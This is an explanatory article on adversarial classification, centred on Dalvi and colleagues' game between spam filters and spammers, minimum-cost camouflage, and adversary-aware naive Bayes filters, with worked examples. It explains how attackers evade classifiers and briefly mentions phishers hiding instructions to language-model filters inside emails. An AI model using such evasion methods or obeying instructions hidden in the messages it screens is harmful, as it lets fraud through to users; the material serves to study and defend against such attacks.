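# Adversary-aware and adversary-unaware classifiers, and what attackers know about them

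## What the classifier expects and what the attacker knows

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or legitimate. Most classifiers learn their rule from a training set, a collection of examples labeled with the correct class, and the usual theory of learning assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as the training set. This is a fair assumption for a program that identifies leaves from photographs, because leaves do not change in response to the program. Spammers, however, study the filter, or at least notice when their mail stops arriving, and rewrite their messages until they get through.

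Such a rewriting is an *evasion attack*, in which the attacker changes an input at decision time so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without altering the training data. Tampering with the training data is called *poisoning*, but older writing on spam does not always distinguish the two. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, used "poisoning" for both.

Spammers began to adapt soon after spam filters began to use machine learning. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) filtered email with a statistical method that later became the most popular choice for spam filters. Spammers responded by writing "vi@gra" for "Viagra" and padding their messages with words from ordinary correspondence. Around 2005 they moved the whole sales pitch into an attached picture. When filter makers began extracting the text from these pictures,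 spammers covered the pictures with random noise. Biggio and Roli note in *Wild Patterns* that, ironically, the noisy pictures resembled the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep spam bots out. Attackers have since turned to filters that use large language models. The attacker in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) rephrases a fraudulent email, mixes languages, or hides instructions to the model in the body of the message.

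Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the first systematic treatment of the contest between classifier and attacker. They described it as a game in which the classifier is penalised for its mistakes and the attacker for each change to a message, and they worked out the best move for each side under stated assumptions, including that the attacker knows the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could find out by sending test messages. Many newer papers date the subject from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could fool networks that recognise images. Biggio and Roli reject that date in favour of 2004. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists a 1988 work by Kearns and Li as an early instance.

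### Errors, costs and naive Bayes

A spam filter produces a *false negative* when it lets spam through and a *false positive* when it flags a legitimate message. An attacker who wants to sell something wants false negatives, but false positives can help too. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, observe that a user whose filter blocks enough real mail will probably switch it off and then see the advertisements.

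Most filters compute a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold, so a designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that the filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail, then compared how much spam they missed. They concede that 10% may sound excessive, and attribute part of it to users who mislabelled messages.

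Where the threshold should go depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule of choosing the label with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. One more advertisement in the inbox is a nuisance, while a lost job offer may be a disaster. Dalvi and colleagues therefore gave their filter 1 point for every correct decision, −1 for every missed spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for every legitimate message it flagged. They tested it on the Ling-Spam collection, which holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. On unaltered mail, raising the penalty for flagging a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000 increased the number of missed spam messages from 94 to 165 and reduced the number of flagged legitimate messages from two to one.

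The filter in that test used *naive Bayes*, the method that Sahami and colleagues had brought to email. It treats a message as a list of features, for instance whether each word in a vocabulary is present or absent. From the training set it counts how often each feature occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail. It then combines the counts as if the features were independent of each other within each class, which is the "naive" part, since in real text words like "credit" and "card" travel together. The *log-odds* of a feature is the logarithm of how much likelier that feature is in spam than in legitimate mail. Under the independence assumption the log-odds of the whole message $x$ is a plain sum:

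$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term belongs to one feature $x_i$, and is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter flags the message when the total exceeds a threshold. Because naive Bayes is just a set of weights and a threshold, it is easy for both spammers and filter designers to analyse. A spammer who knows the weights can calculate exactly how much each added word will change the total.

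The costs determine the cut-off. The filter should flag a message when the odds of spam (not the log-odds) exceed the loss from flagging a legitimate message divided by the loss from passing a spam one. Each loss is measured against the correct decision. With a penalty of 10, the ratio is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5. With the penalties of 100 and 1,000, it is 50.5 and 500.5.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

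An *adversary-unaware* classifier is designed without planning for an attack, so its rule suits inputs that nobody has altered in response to it. A classifier is *adversary-aware* if its designer has worked out what the attacker will probably do and has chosen the rule that is best after the attack has altered the inputs. Regular retraining on fresh mail does not make a classifier adversary-aware. Dalvi and colleagues make this point about methods that track "concept drift", the change of data over time. Those methods allow the source of the data to change, but they do not model the change as a response to the classifier.

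In Dalvi and colleagues' phrase "standard (adversary-unaware) classifier", "adversary-unaware" describes the classifier and implies nothing about what the attacker knows. The attacker who faces this classifier in their paper is about as well informed as an attacker could be.

Does the attacker know the classifier's parameters? Here the parameters are the weights and the threshold. The usual vocabulary has three grades:

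- A *white-box* attacker knows the model fully, including its trained parameters.
- A *grey-box* attacker knows it in part, for example the type of model and the features it uses but not the weights.
- A *black-box* attacker knows only the model's outputs or general facts about it.

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the classifier. Biggio and Roli note that anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and needs some idea of which kinds of change could affect its output. If the detector classifies programs by what they do when they run, inserting code that never runs won't change the result.

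Early defenders of statistical spam filters relied heavily on the attacker's ignorance. According to Graham-Cumming, the programmer Paul Graham argued in 2002 that to outweigh the incriminating words in a message, a spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or work jargon. Graham argued that these words differ from person to person and that the spammer could not find them out. Graham-Cumming's own 2004 experiment gives the argument some support. When he added random words to a short spam message, 0.04% of the altered messages got through, though he did better once he had feedback on which messages had arrived. But Graham's argument covers only filters that learn from one person's mail. Lowd and Meek trained filters for all users at once, on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteer Hotmail users, and the innocent words in such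 a filter are the same for every recipient.

An attacker can know a classifier's parameters without knowing that its designer planned for an attack. In the setting Dalvi and colleagues study, the attacker knows every probability in the naive Bayes model that the designer first trained. He assumes that the designer is unaware of him, so he attacks that original model. The designer has foreseen this and is already using a different rule.

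Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, make the same distinction for image classifiers. They examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and the weakest of their three attackers has the original classifier but does not know that a detector is also running. They call this attacker "zero-knowledge", even though it can compute attacks directly on the classifier. Biggio and Roli use the same term for a black-box attacker. *ATHENA* (2020), which proposes a defence built from many weak ones, follows Carlini and Wagner's usage and specifies that its zero-knowledge attacker has the exact parameters of the undefended model.

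An attacker who knows the rule in force gains little from knowing why the designer chose it, because he can look for the smallest change that gets his message past it. Knowing whether the classifier is adversary-aware matters most to an attacker whose information is partial or out of date, because he can then tell whether the model he studied is the one he will face.

The standard labels don't consistently show whether an attacker knows about the defence, because authors define them differently. NIST defines white-box attacks broadly enough to include knowledge of any protective measures. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a grey-box attacker may know the architecture, the parameters and the training data, and lacks only knowledge of the defence; most other writers would call that attacker white-box. The black-box attacker in *Divided We Fall* (2025) knows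 neither the model nor whether any defence exists, while the one in *ATHENA* knows that a defence exists and has some of the training data. A claim that a defence withstood "black-box attacks" therefore doesn't show whether the attackers knew there was a defence. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticised researchers for using the term inconsistently and asked them to state exactly what access they allow. It is clearer to use the white-, grey- and black-box labels only for knowledge of the model, and to say separately whether the attacker knows of the defence.

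### A filter with two words

A spam filter with a vocabulary of two words, "free" and "meeting", can show what depends on each of these questions. The example assumes that half of all mail is spam, close to the 44.99% of global email that the security company Kaspersky (2026) reported for 2025. "Free" appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and "meeting" in 10% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail. Within each class, the two words occur independently.

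The attacker can add either word to a spam message, but he cannot remove words or change anyone else's mail. Dalvi and colleagues used the same restriction in their simplest experiment to represent a spammer who will not change the sales pitch but will add irrelevant words to it.

Because spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first term of the sum is zero and only the words count. In natural logarithms, the presence of "free" contributes +2.08 and its absence −1.50. The presence of "meeting" contributes −2.20 and its absence +2.20. A message with both words therefore scores 2.08 − 2.20, or −0.12, just on the legitimate side of zero. There are only four possible messages:

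| Message contains | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Odds of spam | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 72% | 1% | 72 | 4.28 |
| neither word | 18% | 9% | 2 | 0.69 |
| both words | 8% | 9% | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| "meeting" only | 2% | 81% | 0.025 | −3.70 |

The filter's use of these numbers depends on the threshold. At 5.5 and 50.5, the cut-offs that follow from the two lower penalties in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, it would flag only messages that contain "free" without "meeting". It would miss 28% of spam and flag 1% of legitimate mail. At 500.5 it would flag nothing, since no message in this tiny vocabulary provides strong enough evidence of spam.

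Suppose instead that the two errors are equally bad. The cut-off is then even odds, a log-odds of zero, and the filter flags the messages in the top two rows of the table, which are the ones without "meeting". The word "free" changes the score but never the decision. Spam gets through when it contains "meeting", which is 8% plus 2%, or 10% of the time. Legitimate mail gets flagged when it lacks "meeting", which is 1% plus 9%, or 10% of the time. With the two kinds of mail equally common, the average error is 0.10. The independence assumption is true here by construction, so naive Bayes computes the exact probabilities, and no other rule based on these two words makes fewer errors on unaltered mail.

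## The best attack on a classifier whose parameters are known

The toy filter's average error of 0.10 holds only for unaltered mail. What a spammer can do to the filter depends on what he wants, what each alteration costs him and how much he knows about the filter. Dalvi and colleagues devised a game that assigns numbers to his goals and costs and makes assumptions about his knowledge. They call the players Classifier and Adversary, here the filter's designer and the spammer.

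### The players and their payoffs

The designer chooses a rule $C$ that labels every possible message. The attacker chooses a rule $A$ and sends $A(x)$ in place of each message $x$.

The designer receives $U_C(y_C,y)$ when the classifier assigns the label $y_C$ to a message whose true class is $y$. The 1, −1 and −10 in the Ling-Spam experiment are values of $U_C$. Measuring feature $i$ reduces the designer's payoff by $V_i$. Looking up a word in an email takes almost no effort, but in counter-terrorism, another application Dalvi and colleagues have in mind, a measurement may require staff and expensive equipment, so some features may not be worth measuring.

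The attacker receives $U_A(y_C,y)$, which is positive when his spam gets through, negative when the filter catches it, and zero for legitimate mail, however the filter labels it. Changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ has a cost $W_i(x_i,x_i')$, and the total cost $W(x,x')$ is the sum over the features he changes. The cost can be a less effective message rather than money. An advertisement without the words "free" and "sale" sells less, and a spammer won't change his message so much that it sells nothing.

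Each player wants the highest average payoff over all mail:

$$\text{designer: }\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\Big[U_C\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-\sum_{i\text{ measured}}V_i\Big]\qquad \text{attacker: }\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\Big[U_A\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

The attacker can alter only malicious inputs, so $A(x)=x$ for every legitimate message. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, adopt the same rule and think it fits most security settings. The rule excludes an attacker who wants the filter to block legitimate mail, a variant that Dalvi and colleagues list among their open problems. Under this rule, no attack in this game can change the false positive rate while the filter stays the same.

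Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Dalvi and colleagues did not compute one for the general game because the designer has too many strategies. Each strategy is a rule that labels every possible message. A vocabulary of five words allows 32 messages and more than four billion rules, and a real vocabulary has thousands of words. The best known algorithms for finding an equilibrium in games of this type can take time exponential in the number of strategies.

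Dalvi and colleagues do prove a theorem for one special case, in which every alteration costs the attacker either one unit or an infinite amount. An equilibrium then always exists and can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But the calculation requires the exact probability of every message, which neither player knows. Dalvi and colleagues also doubt that an equilibrium would be much use, because equilibrium strategies assume an opponent who plays optimally, and the theory doesn't show how to respond to the many spammers who don't. They left the general question open. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) later gave an efficient algorithm for finding all the equilibria of a narrower classification game.

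Instead of an equilibrium, Dalvi and colleagues study a sequence of moves that looks more like the history of spam. The designer trains a filter as if nobody will interfere. The attacker then finds his best plan against that filter, and the designer works out the best reply to that plan. This section covers only the attacker's move.

### What the attacker knows and what he believes

Assumption 1 in the paper is that both players have complete information. They know each other's payoffs and costs, which features the filter measures, and every probability in the designer's trained naive Bayes model. The attacker can work out the filter's weights from the probabilities and its threshold from the designer's payoffs. From the list of measured features, he can tell which changes would be wasted effort. The designer's knowledge of the attacker's costs doesn't help the attacker, because the designer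 needs it to respond to him.

Assumption 2 is the attacker's belief that the designer isn't expecting him and still uses the plain naive Bayes model. Since he treats the classifier as fixed, finding the best attack becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. The belief can also hurt him, because he stops altering a message as soon as it crosses the original model's threshold, and a designer who foresees this can look for camouflaged spam just past that threshold.

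Few people defend Assumption 1 as a description of real attackers. Dalvi and colleagues thought it unlikely to hold in practice, though they expected each side to have a rough idea of the other's parameters. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls such conditions untenable in security. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, say that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders, but that assuming it can be useful when the designer has to move first and the attacker has time to study the result. The assumption also gives an upper bound on attackers' success, because against a fixed filter no attacker with the same costs and the same permitted changes can do better than one who knows everything.

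Naveiro and colleagues model an attacker who is unsure of the filter by giving him a probability $p(x')$ that it will flag the altered message $x'$. Suppose he gains $\Delta U_A=U_A(\text{pass},\text{spam})-U_A(\text{flag},\text{spam})$ by getting a spam message through, and changing $x$ to $x'$ reduces his utility by $W(x,x')$. He should then pick the $x'$ with the largest value of $\Delta U_A\,(1-p(x'))-W(x,x')$. He may add a few more innocent words than he strictly needs, to lower the chance of being flagged. Under complete information $p(x')$ is always 0 or 1, so he has no reason to add extra words.

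### Minimum cost camouflage

Dalvi and colleagues use the word *gap* for the amount by which a message's log-odds exceed the logarithm of the cost-based threshold:

$$\text{gap}(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}-\log\frac{U_C(\text{legit},\text{legit})-U_C(\text{spam},\text{legit})}{U_C(\text{spam},\text{spam})-U_C(\text{legit},\text{spam})}$$

The first argument of $U_C$ is the filter's label and the second is the true label, so the fraction on the right equals 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 in the Ling-Spam experiment. The filter flags a message when the gap is positive. Otherwise the message already gets through, so the attacker doesn't change it.

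When the gap is positive he has to bring it down to zero or below. Because naive Bayes adds up one term per feature, each change has its own fixed effect, whatever else he changes. Write $\mathrm{LO}(x_i)$ for the log-odds of feature $i$ at its present value. Changing the value to $x_i'$ lowers the total by

$$\Delta_{i,x_i'}=\mathrm{LO}(x_i)-\mathrm{LO}(x_i')$$

The attacker's decision is then a list of yes-or-no choices. Let $\delta_{i,x_i'}$ be 1 if he changes feature $i$ to $x_i'$ and 0 if he doesn't. He wants the cheapest list that closes the gap:

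$$\min\ \sum_{i}\sum_{x_i'}W_i(x_i,x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\sum_{x_i'}\Delta_{i,x_i'}\,\delta_{i,x_i'}\ \ge\ \text{gap}(x),\qquad \sum_{x_i'}\delta_{i,x_i'}\le 1\ \text{ for each } i$$

The last condition stops the attacker from giving one feature two values. The problem is an integer linear program because the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, which must be whole numbers. Its solution is the *minimum cost camouflage*, $\text{MCC}(x)$, the lowest-cost altered version of the message $x$ that the filter labels innocent.

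The cheapest camouflage may still cost more than it is worth. The attacker's full strategy is therefore

$$A(x)=\begin{cases}\text{MCC}(x) & \text{if the filter flags } x \text{ and } W(x,\text{MCC}(x))<\Delta U_A\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the spammer gains 20 from each delivered message and loses 1 for each word he adds, so he gives up on any message that would need more than about twenty extra words.

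After researchers found that tiny changes could fool image classifiers, they largely stopped describing attacks this way and instead limited how far an altered image could be from the original. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, return to costs for data such as bank transactions. They point out that it makes little sense to ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but the change certainly costs the fraudster something. Their attacker goes ahead when his gain minus his cost reaches a chosen margin. With a margin of zero, this is nearly Dalvi and colleagues' rule, but the gain can differ from one input to the next, since a fraudulent payment of $2,000 is worth more than one of $200.

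### Finding the cheapest change

An attacker who ranks the possible changes by how much they lower the log-odds per unit of cost, and makes the best ones first until the message gets through, can miss the lowest-cost camouflage. Suppose the gap is 5 and he has two changes available. Change A lowers the log-odds by 3 at a cost of 2, or 1.5 per unit of cost. Change B lowers them by 5 at a cost of 4, or 1.25 per unit. He makes A first, which leaves a gap of 2, and then has to make B as well, for a total cost of 6, although B alone would have closed the gap at a cost of 4.

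The error can also make him give up on a profitable message, rather than just spend an extra 2. If a delivered message is worth 5 to him, he concludes from the greedy calculation that this one isn't worth camouflaging, and he misses a profit of 1.

Greedy choice fails because the attacker must make each change completely or not at all. If he could make two fifths of B after making A, his total cost would be only 3.6, and following the ranking would give him the lowest-cost attack. The same difficulty makes the classic knapsack problem hard. In that problem, a hiker wants the most valuable selection of items that stays within a weight limit. The attacker's problem takes the same form when he decides which changes to leave out. A and B together lower the log-odds by 8, which is 3 more than he needs, so he can leave out changes whose combined effect is at most 3, and he wants to save as much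 as possible. Leaving out A stays within that limit and saves him 2, but leaving out B would exceed it.

This correspondence makes the integer program NP-hard. No known method finds the minimum-cost camouflage quickly in every case, and such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. Trying every combination of words is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $2^{10{,}000}$ of them, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

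The hardness is of a mild sort, however, because it comes from having to treat the log-odds as exact numbers. Dalvi and colleagues round them to multiples of a small step, so that the gap becomes a whole number of steps, and then use dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem out of stored answers to smaller ones. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of lowering the log-odds by at least $w$ steps using only the first $i$ features. For feature $i$ the attacker tries each value in turn, including the present one, which costs nothing and lowers nothing:

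$$F(i,w)=\min_{x_i'}\Big[F\big(i-1,\;w-\Delta_{i,x_i'}\big)+W_i(x_i,x_i')\Big]$$

The recursion ends at $F(i,w)=0$ when $w\le 0$, since the gap is closed, and at $F(0,w)=\infty$ when $w>0$, since no features remain. With changes A and B and a step of 1, the stored answers are these:

| Log-odds to remove | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost using A only | 2 | 2 | 2 | impossible | impossible |
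| Lowest cost using A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom right entry is the answer that the greedy choice missed. The attacker can't leave B out, because A alone can't remove 5. Making B for 4 leaves nothing more to remove, so the entry is 4.

The running time is at most proportional to the number of steps in the gap times the total number of values that the features can take. A gap of 5 with a step of 0.01 gives 500 steps, and 10,000 words that are either present or absent give 20,000 values, so the bound is around ten million operations. The attacker can get as close to the true minimum as he likes by using a smaller step, but the computation then takes longer.

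The attacker can often skip the calculation. If the best change gives less log-odds per unit of cost than $\text{gap}(x)/\Delta U_A$, he cannot close the gap without spending more than his gain, so he should send the message as it is. With changes A and B and a gain of 3, he would need 5/3, or about 1.67, per unit, but the best change gives only 1.5. Passing this test does not guarantee that camouflage is worthwhile. At a gain of 3.5 he needs about 1.43 per unit, so A passes, but the cheapest camouflage still costs 4, which is more than he would gain.

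When all changes to a linear classifier's input cost the same, greedy choice is optimal, because the attacker only has to make as few changes as possible and should start with the most effective. In Dalvi and colleagues' simplest experiment, every added word cost one unit, and calculating the attack took less than 5 milliseconds per email. When the cost depended on the number of letters added, it took about 500 milliseconds. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves the equal-cost result for every linear classifier with yes-or-no features. The paper is about explaining decisions, for instance by telling the author of a rejected paper the smallest revision that would have got it accepted, but this is mathematically the same problem as the attacker's. It also proves that for neural networks the problem is NP-complete,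 even when all changes cost the same and the network has only a few layers.

When changes have unequal costs, a greedy rule can still keep the attacker's total cost to at most twice the minimum. *Heuristics for the 0-1 Min-Knapsack Problem* (Csirik, Frenk and colleagues, 1991) proves this bound for the same minimisation problem, without an attacker, using a greedy rule that compares several candidate selections and keeps the lowest-cost one. The rule's total can come close to the bound. Suppose the gap is 100 and three changes lower the log-odds by 1, 98 and 99, at costs of 1, 98 and 99. All three have the same ratio of cost to reduction, so the rule may take them in that order and need all three, for a total of 198. The first and third together would have cost 100. A slower version, which also tries building a solution around each of the large changes, stays within one and a half times the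 minimum.

Measurements on real data are more favorable to the greedy attacker than the guarantee is. Kireev and colleagues attacked fraud detectors by repeatedly making the change that most affected the classifier's score per unit of cost, then compared the total cost with the minimum found by exhaustive search. Their attacker sees only the classifier's scores, and two of their three types of model are not linear. The median ratio was 1, so the greedy attack achieved the minimum cost for at least half of the inputs. The mean was 1.8, and a few inputs cost over 100 times the minimum. An attacker who watches his costs would abandon those few, so a designer who tests a filter only with greedy attacks will sometimes count an input as safe when it could be camouflaged at low cost.

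### The toy filter under attack

The spammer doesn't need this machinery against the two-word filter. The filter's threshold is a log-odds of zero, so a flagged message's gap equals its log-odds, which is 4.28 with only "free" and 0.69 with neither word. The spammer can only add words, and adding "free" to a message with neither would raise its log-odds. Adding "meeting" replaces a contribution of +2.20 with one of −2.20, which lowers the log-odds by 4.39 (the contributions are rounded), enough to get either message past the filter.

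The minimum cost camouflage of every flagged message is therefore the same message with "meeting" added. The spammer uses it as long as adding one word costs him less than he earns from a delivered message. The added word moves the "free" messages to −0.12, just inside the innocent region. He sends the 10% of spam that already contained "meeting" unaltered.

| Message contains | Share of spam before | Share of spam after | Share of legitimate mail | Filter's label |
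|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 72% | 0% | 1% | spam |
| neither word | 18% | 0% | 9% | spam |
| both words | 8% | 80% | 9% | legitimate |
| "meeting" only | 2% | 20% | 81% | legitimate |

All the spam now gets through. The filter still flags 10% of the legitimate mail, which the attacker hasn't changed, so the average error rises from 0.10 to (1.00 + 0.10)/2, or 0.55. Switching the filter off would lower the average error to 0.50, because the filter now blocks only legitimate mail.

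Raising the threshold to odds of 5.5 doesn't help. The filter would still flag the "free"-only messages and no others, but their gap shrinks from 4.28 to 2.57, so the same added word easily gets them through. The average error rises from 0.145 to 0.505.

Real filters weigh many more words, so a single added word counts for less. Ríos Insua and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter on Spambase, a public collection of email data, and let the attacker add one word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%, and overall accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The 50% is an average over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test sets, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so the damage from one word varied widely with the mail used to train the filter.

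## A classifier that expects the attack

The spammer disguised his messages to get past plain naive Bayes, assuming the designer would not anticipate this. Dalvi and colleagues then let the designer respond. The designer can't stop the spammer from rewriting messages but, under complete information, can work out how he would rewrite every possible one, and therefore what spam will look like when it arrives. The adversary-aware classifier is the best filter for that altered spam.

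### What the attack changes

Dalvi and colleagues need three more assumptions. Under Assumption 3, the designer takes it that the attacker follows his best strategy exactly.

Assumption 4 is that nobody has tampered with the training set, so the designer's counts describe spam as it was before anyone reacted to the filter. This is hard to arrange because spammers have often already rewritten the spam in a working mail system to get past an earlier filter.

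Assumption 5 is that every change has a cost, and that changing a feature directly from one value to another never costs more than going through a third value. Dalvi and colleagues think this holds in most real domains, since an attacker can always make the change in two steps if that costs less.

The filter's decision depends on how common spam is, how common legitimate mail is, and how likely the message $x'$ is under each class. The attacker rewrites spam but sends no more of it, so the first two stay the same. He doesn't touch legitimate mail, so $P(x'\mid\text{legit})$ also stays the same. Only the probability of seeing $x'$ as spam changes. Its new value is the total probability of all the spam that ends up as $x'$:

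$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\neq x',\ A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})\;+\;I(x')\,P(x'\mid\text{spam})$$

The sum runs over the other messages that the attacker would turn into $x'$. The last term covers spam that was $x'$ from the start. $I(x')$ is 1 if the attacker would leave such a message unchanged and 0 if he would rewrite it. He leaves it unchanged if the plain filter already passes it or if camouflage would cost more than he gains.

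The designer puts $P_A$ in place of the old probability and keeps the cut-off that follows from the costs of the two errors. What happens to a message then depends on how the plain filter treats it:

- If the plain filter flags the message and camouflage would pay, no spammer sends it in that form. Its spam probability is zero, and the aware filter passes it.
- If the plain filter flags the message and camouflage would not pay, the spammer sends it as it is. Nothing has changed, and the aware filter flags it too.
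- If the plain filter passes the message, its spam probability grows by that of every message the attacker would disguise as this one. When the increase is large enough, the aware filter flags it.

The aware filter catches disguised spam and also lets through mail that the plain filter blocked, including messages that look like blatant advertising.

### Finding the originals

The sum in the formula is hard to compute. If the spammer only adds words, a message with 100 different words could have come from any of $2^{100}$ original messages. Gallego Alcalá gives a similar example from Spambase, where a vocabulary of 54 words allows $2^{54}$ manipulations, or about 18 quadrillion. Dalvi and colleagues avoid listing every possibility by assuming that the attacker makes no more changes than necessary.

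If every change has a cost, the spammer makes only the changes he needs. So if $x'$ is his minimum-cost camouflage, undoing any one change must make the plain filter flag the message again. The designer can therefore set one feature of the received message to another value it might originally have had and run the plain filter on the result. If the filter does not flag it, the spammer did not change the feature from that value.

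Theorem 5.2 extends this to groups of changes. Suppose the lowest-cost camouflage for a message is to add "agenda" and "minutes". Then an otherwise identical message that already contains "agenda" has the same camouflage, reached by adding "minutes". The proof is by contradiction. If the second message had a lower-cost way past the filter, the spammer could have added "agenda" to the original and then taken that way. By Assumption 5, going there directly would have cost no more, so adding both words was not the lowest-cost option.

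The theorem lets the designer test changes one at a time. If changing one feature of $x'$ back to a possible original value does not produce a message whose camouflage is $x'$, then no original with that value became $x'$, however many other features the attacker changed. The number of tests is at most the total number of possible feature values, which is thousands for a real vocabulary.

Changes that pass the test separately can still fail it together. Suppose that adding either "agenda" or "minutes" lowers a message's log-odds by 2 at a cost of 1, and adding "linguistics" lowers them by 5 at a cost of 1.5. The received message contains "agenda" and "minutes" but not "linguistics", and its log-odds are 1 below the threshold. Without one of its two words, the log-odds would be 1 above the threshold, and adding that word back would be the lowest-cost way to get below it. Without both words,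 the log-odds would be 3 above. Adding both would cost 2, but adding "linguistics" alone would be enough and would cost 1.5, so the spammer would have done that instead. If "linguistics" had cost 3, he would have added "agenda" and "minutes".

Theorem 5.4 therefore gives bounds on the sum rather than its value. Let $S$ be the set of single changes that pass the test, each written as a feature $i$ and the value $v$ to put back, and let $x'_{[i=v]}$ be the received message with that one value put back. Then

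$$\sum_{(i,v)\in S}P(x'_{[i=v]}\mid\text{spam})\ \le\ \sum_{x\neq x',\ A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})\ \le\ P(x'\mid\text{spam})\left[\prod_i\left(1+\sum_{v:(i,v)\in S}\frac{P(x'_{[i=v]}\mid\text{spam})}{P(x'\mid\text{spam})}\right)-1\right]$$

The lower bound counts only the originals that are one change away from $x'$. The upper bound counts every combination of changes in $S$ as if the attacker would have made it. If the lower bound is enough to justify flagging the message, the filter can safely flag it, and if the upper bound is not enough, the filter can safely pass it. Otherwise, the designer can check the combinations one by one, provided that $S$ is small.

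Dalvi and colleagues used the lower bound in their experiments and found that it worked well. Computing it took less than 5 milliseconds per email, even in the setting where computing the attack took about 500 milliseconds. Because the lower bound can only understate the probability of spam, any errors it causes let spam through rather than block legitimate mail.

### The toy filter, second round

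The attack on the two-word filter moved all the spam into the two kinds of message that contain "meeting". The designer knows this and recalculates the odds:

| Message contains | Share of spam after the attack | Share of legitimate mail | Odds of spam | Aware filter's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 0% | 1% | 0 | legitimate |
| neither word | 0% | 9% | 0 | legitimate |
| both words | 80% | 9% | 8.9 | spam |
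| "meeting" only | 20% | 81% | 0.25 | legitimate |

If missing spam and flagging legitimate mail are equally bad, the aware filter flags only messages that contain both words. It misses 20% of spam and flags 9% of legitimate mail, for an average error of 0.145. The attack raised the plain filter's average error from 0.10 to 0.55, and the aware filter eliminates nine tenths of that increase.

The bounds are exact here because each disguised message is only one change from its original. For a message with both words, the only change that passes the test is removing "meeting". That leaves the message with only "free", which makes up 72% of spam. Adding the 8% of spam that had both words from the start gives 80%.

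The 80% is ten times the original 8%. The factor of ten comes from the word "meeting" alone. Only 10% of spam contained the word from the start, so for each of those messages there are nine to which the spammer added it as camouflage. A word that occurs in one spam message in a thousand would multiply the spam probability by a thousand. Adding a rarer word therefore helps the spammer more against the plain filter, but it is also stronger evidence of spam to a designer who expects him to add it.

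An added word is evidence of spam only when the original message would have needed it to get past the filter. In the toy example, "meeting" without "free" is still good evidence of legitimate mail, because few spam messages start out with neither word.

The aware filter's decisions still depend on the costs of errors. At a cut-off of 5.5, it makes the same decisions, since 8.9 is above the cut-off. At 50.5 it flags nothing, which is the right choice because the plain filter at that cut-off would catch no spam after the attack and would still block the 1% of legitimate mail that contains "free" without "meeting".

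### The experiments on real mail

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two collections, Ling-Spam and Email-Data. Email-Data has 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones, of which 370 are about conferences and 272 about jobs. Following standard practice, they divided each collection into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

The simulated spammer worked under one of three sets of rules. In the first, he could add words at a cost of 1 each. In the second, he could add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, as if he paid for every bit he sent, so adding 200 characters used up his gain of 20 from a delivered message. In the third, he could only replace words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, at a cost of 1 per replacement. The third set represents a spammer who wants to say that his product is cheap without using the word "free".

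The table gives the results for the 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages in Ling-Spam. Each cell shows the number of spam messages missed, then the number of legitimate messages flagged.

| Attack | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | plain | 94 / 2 | 123 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Added words, cost per word | plain | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Added words, cost per word | aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
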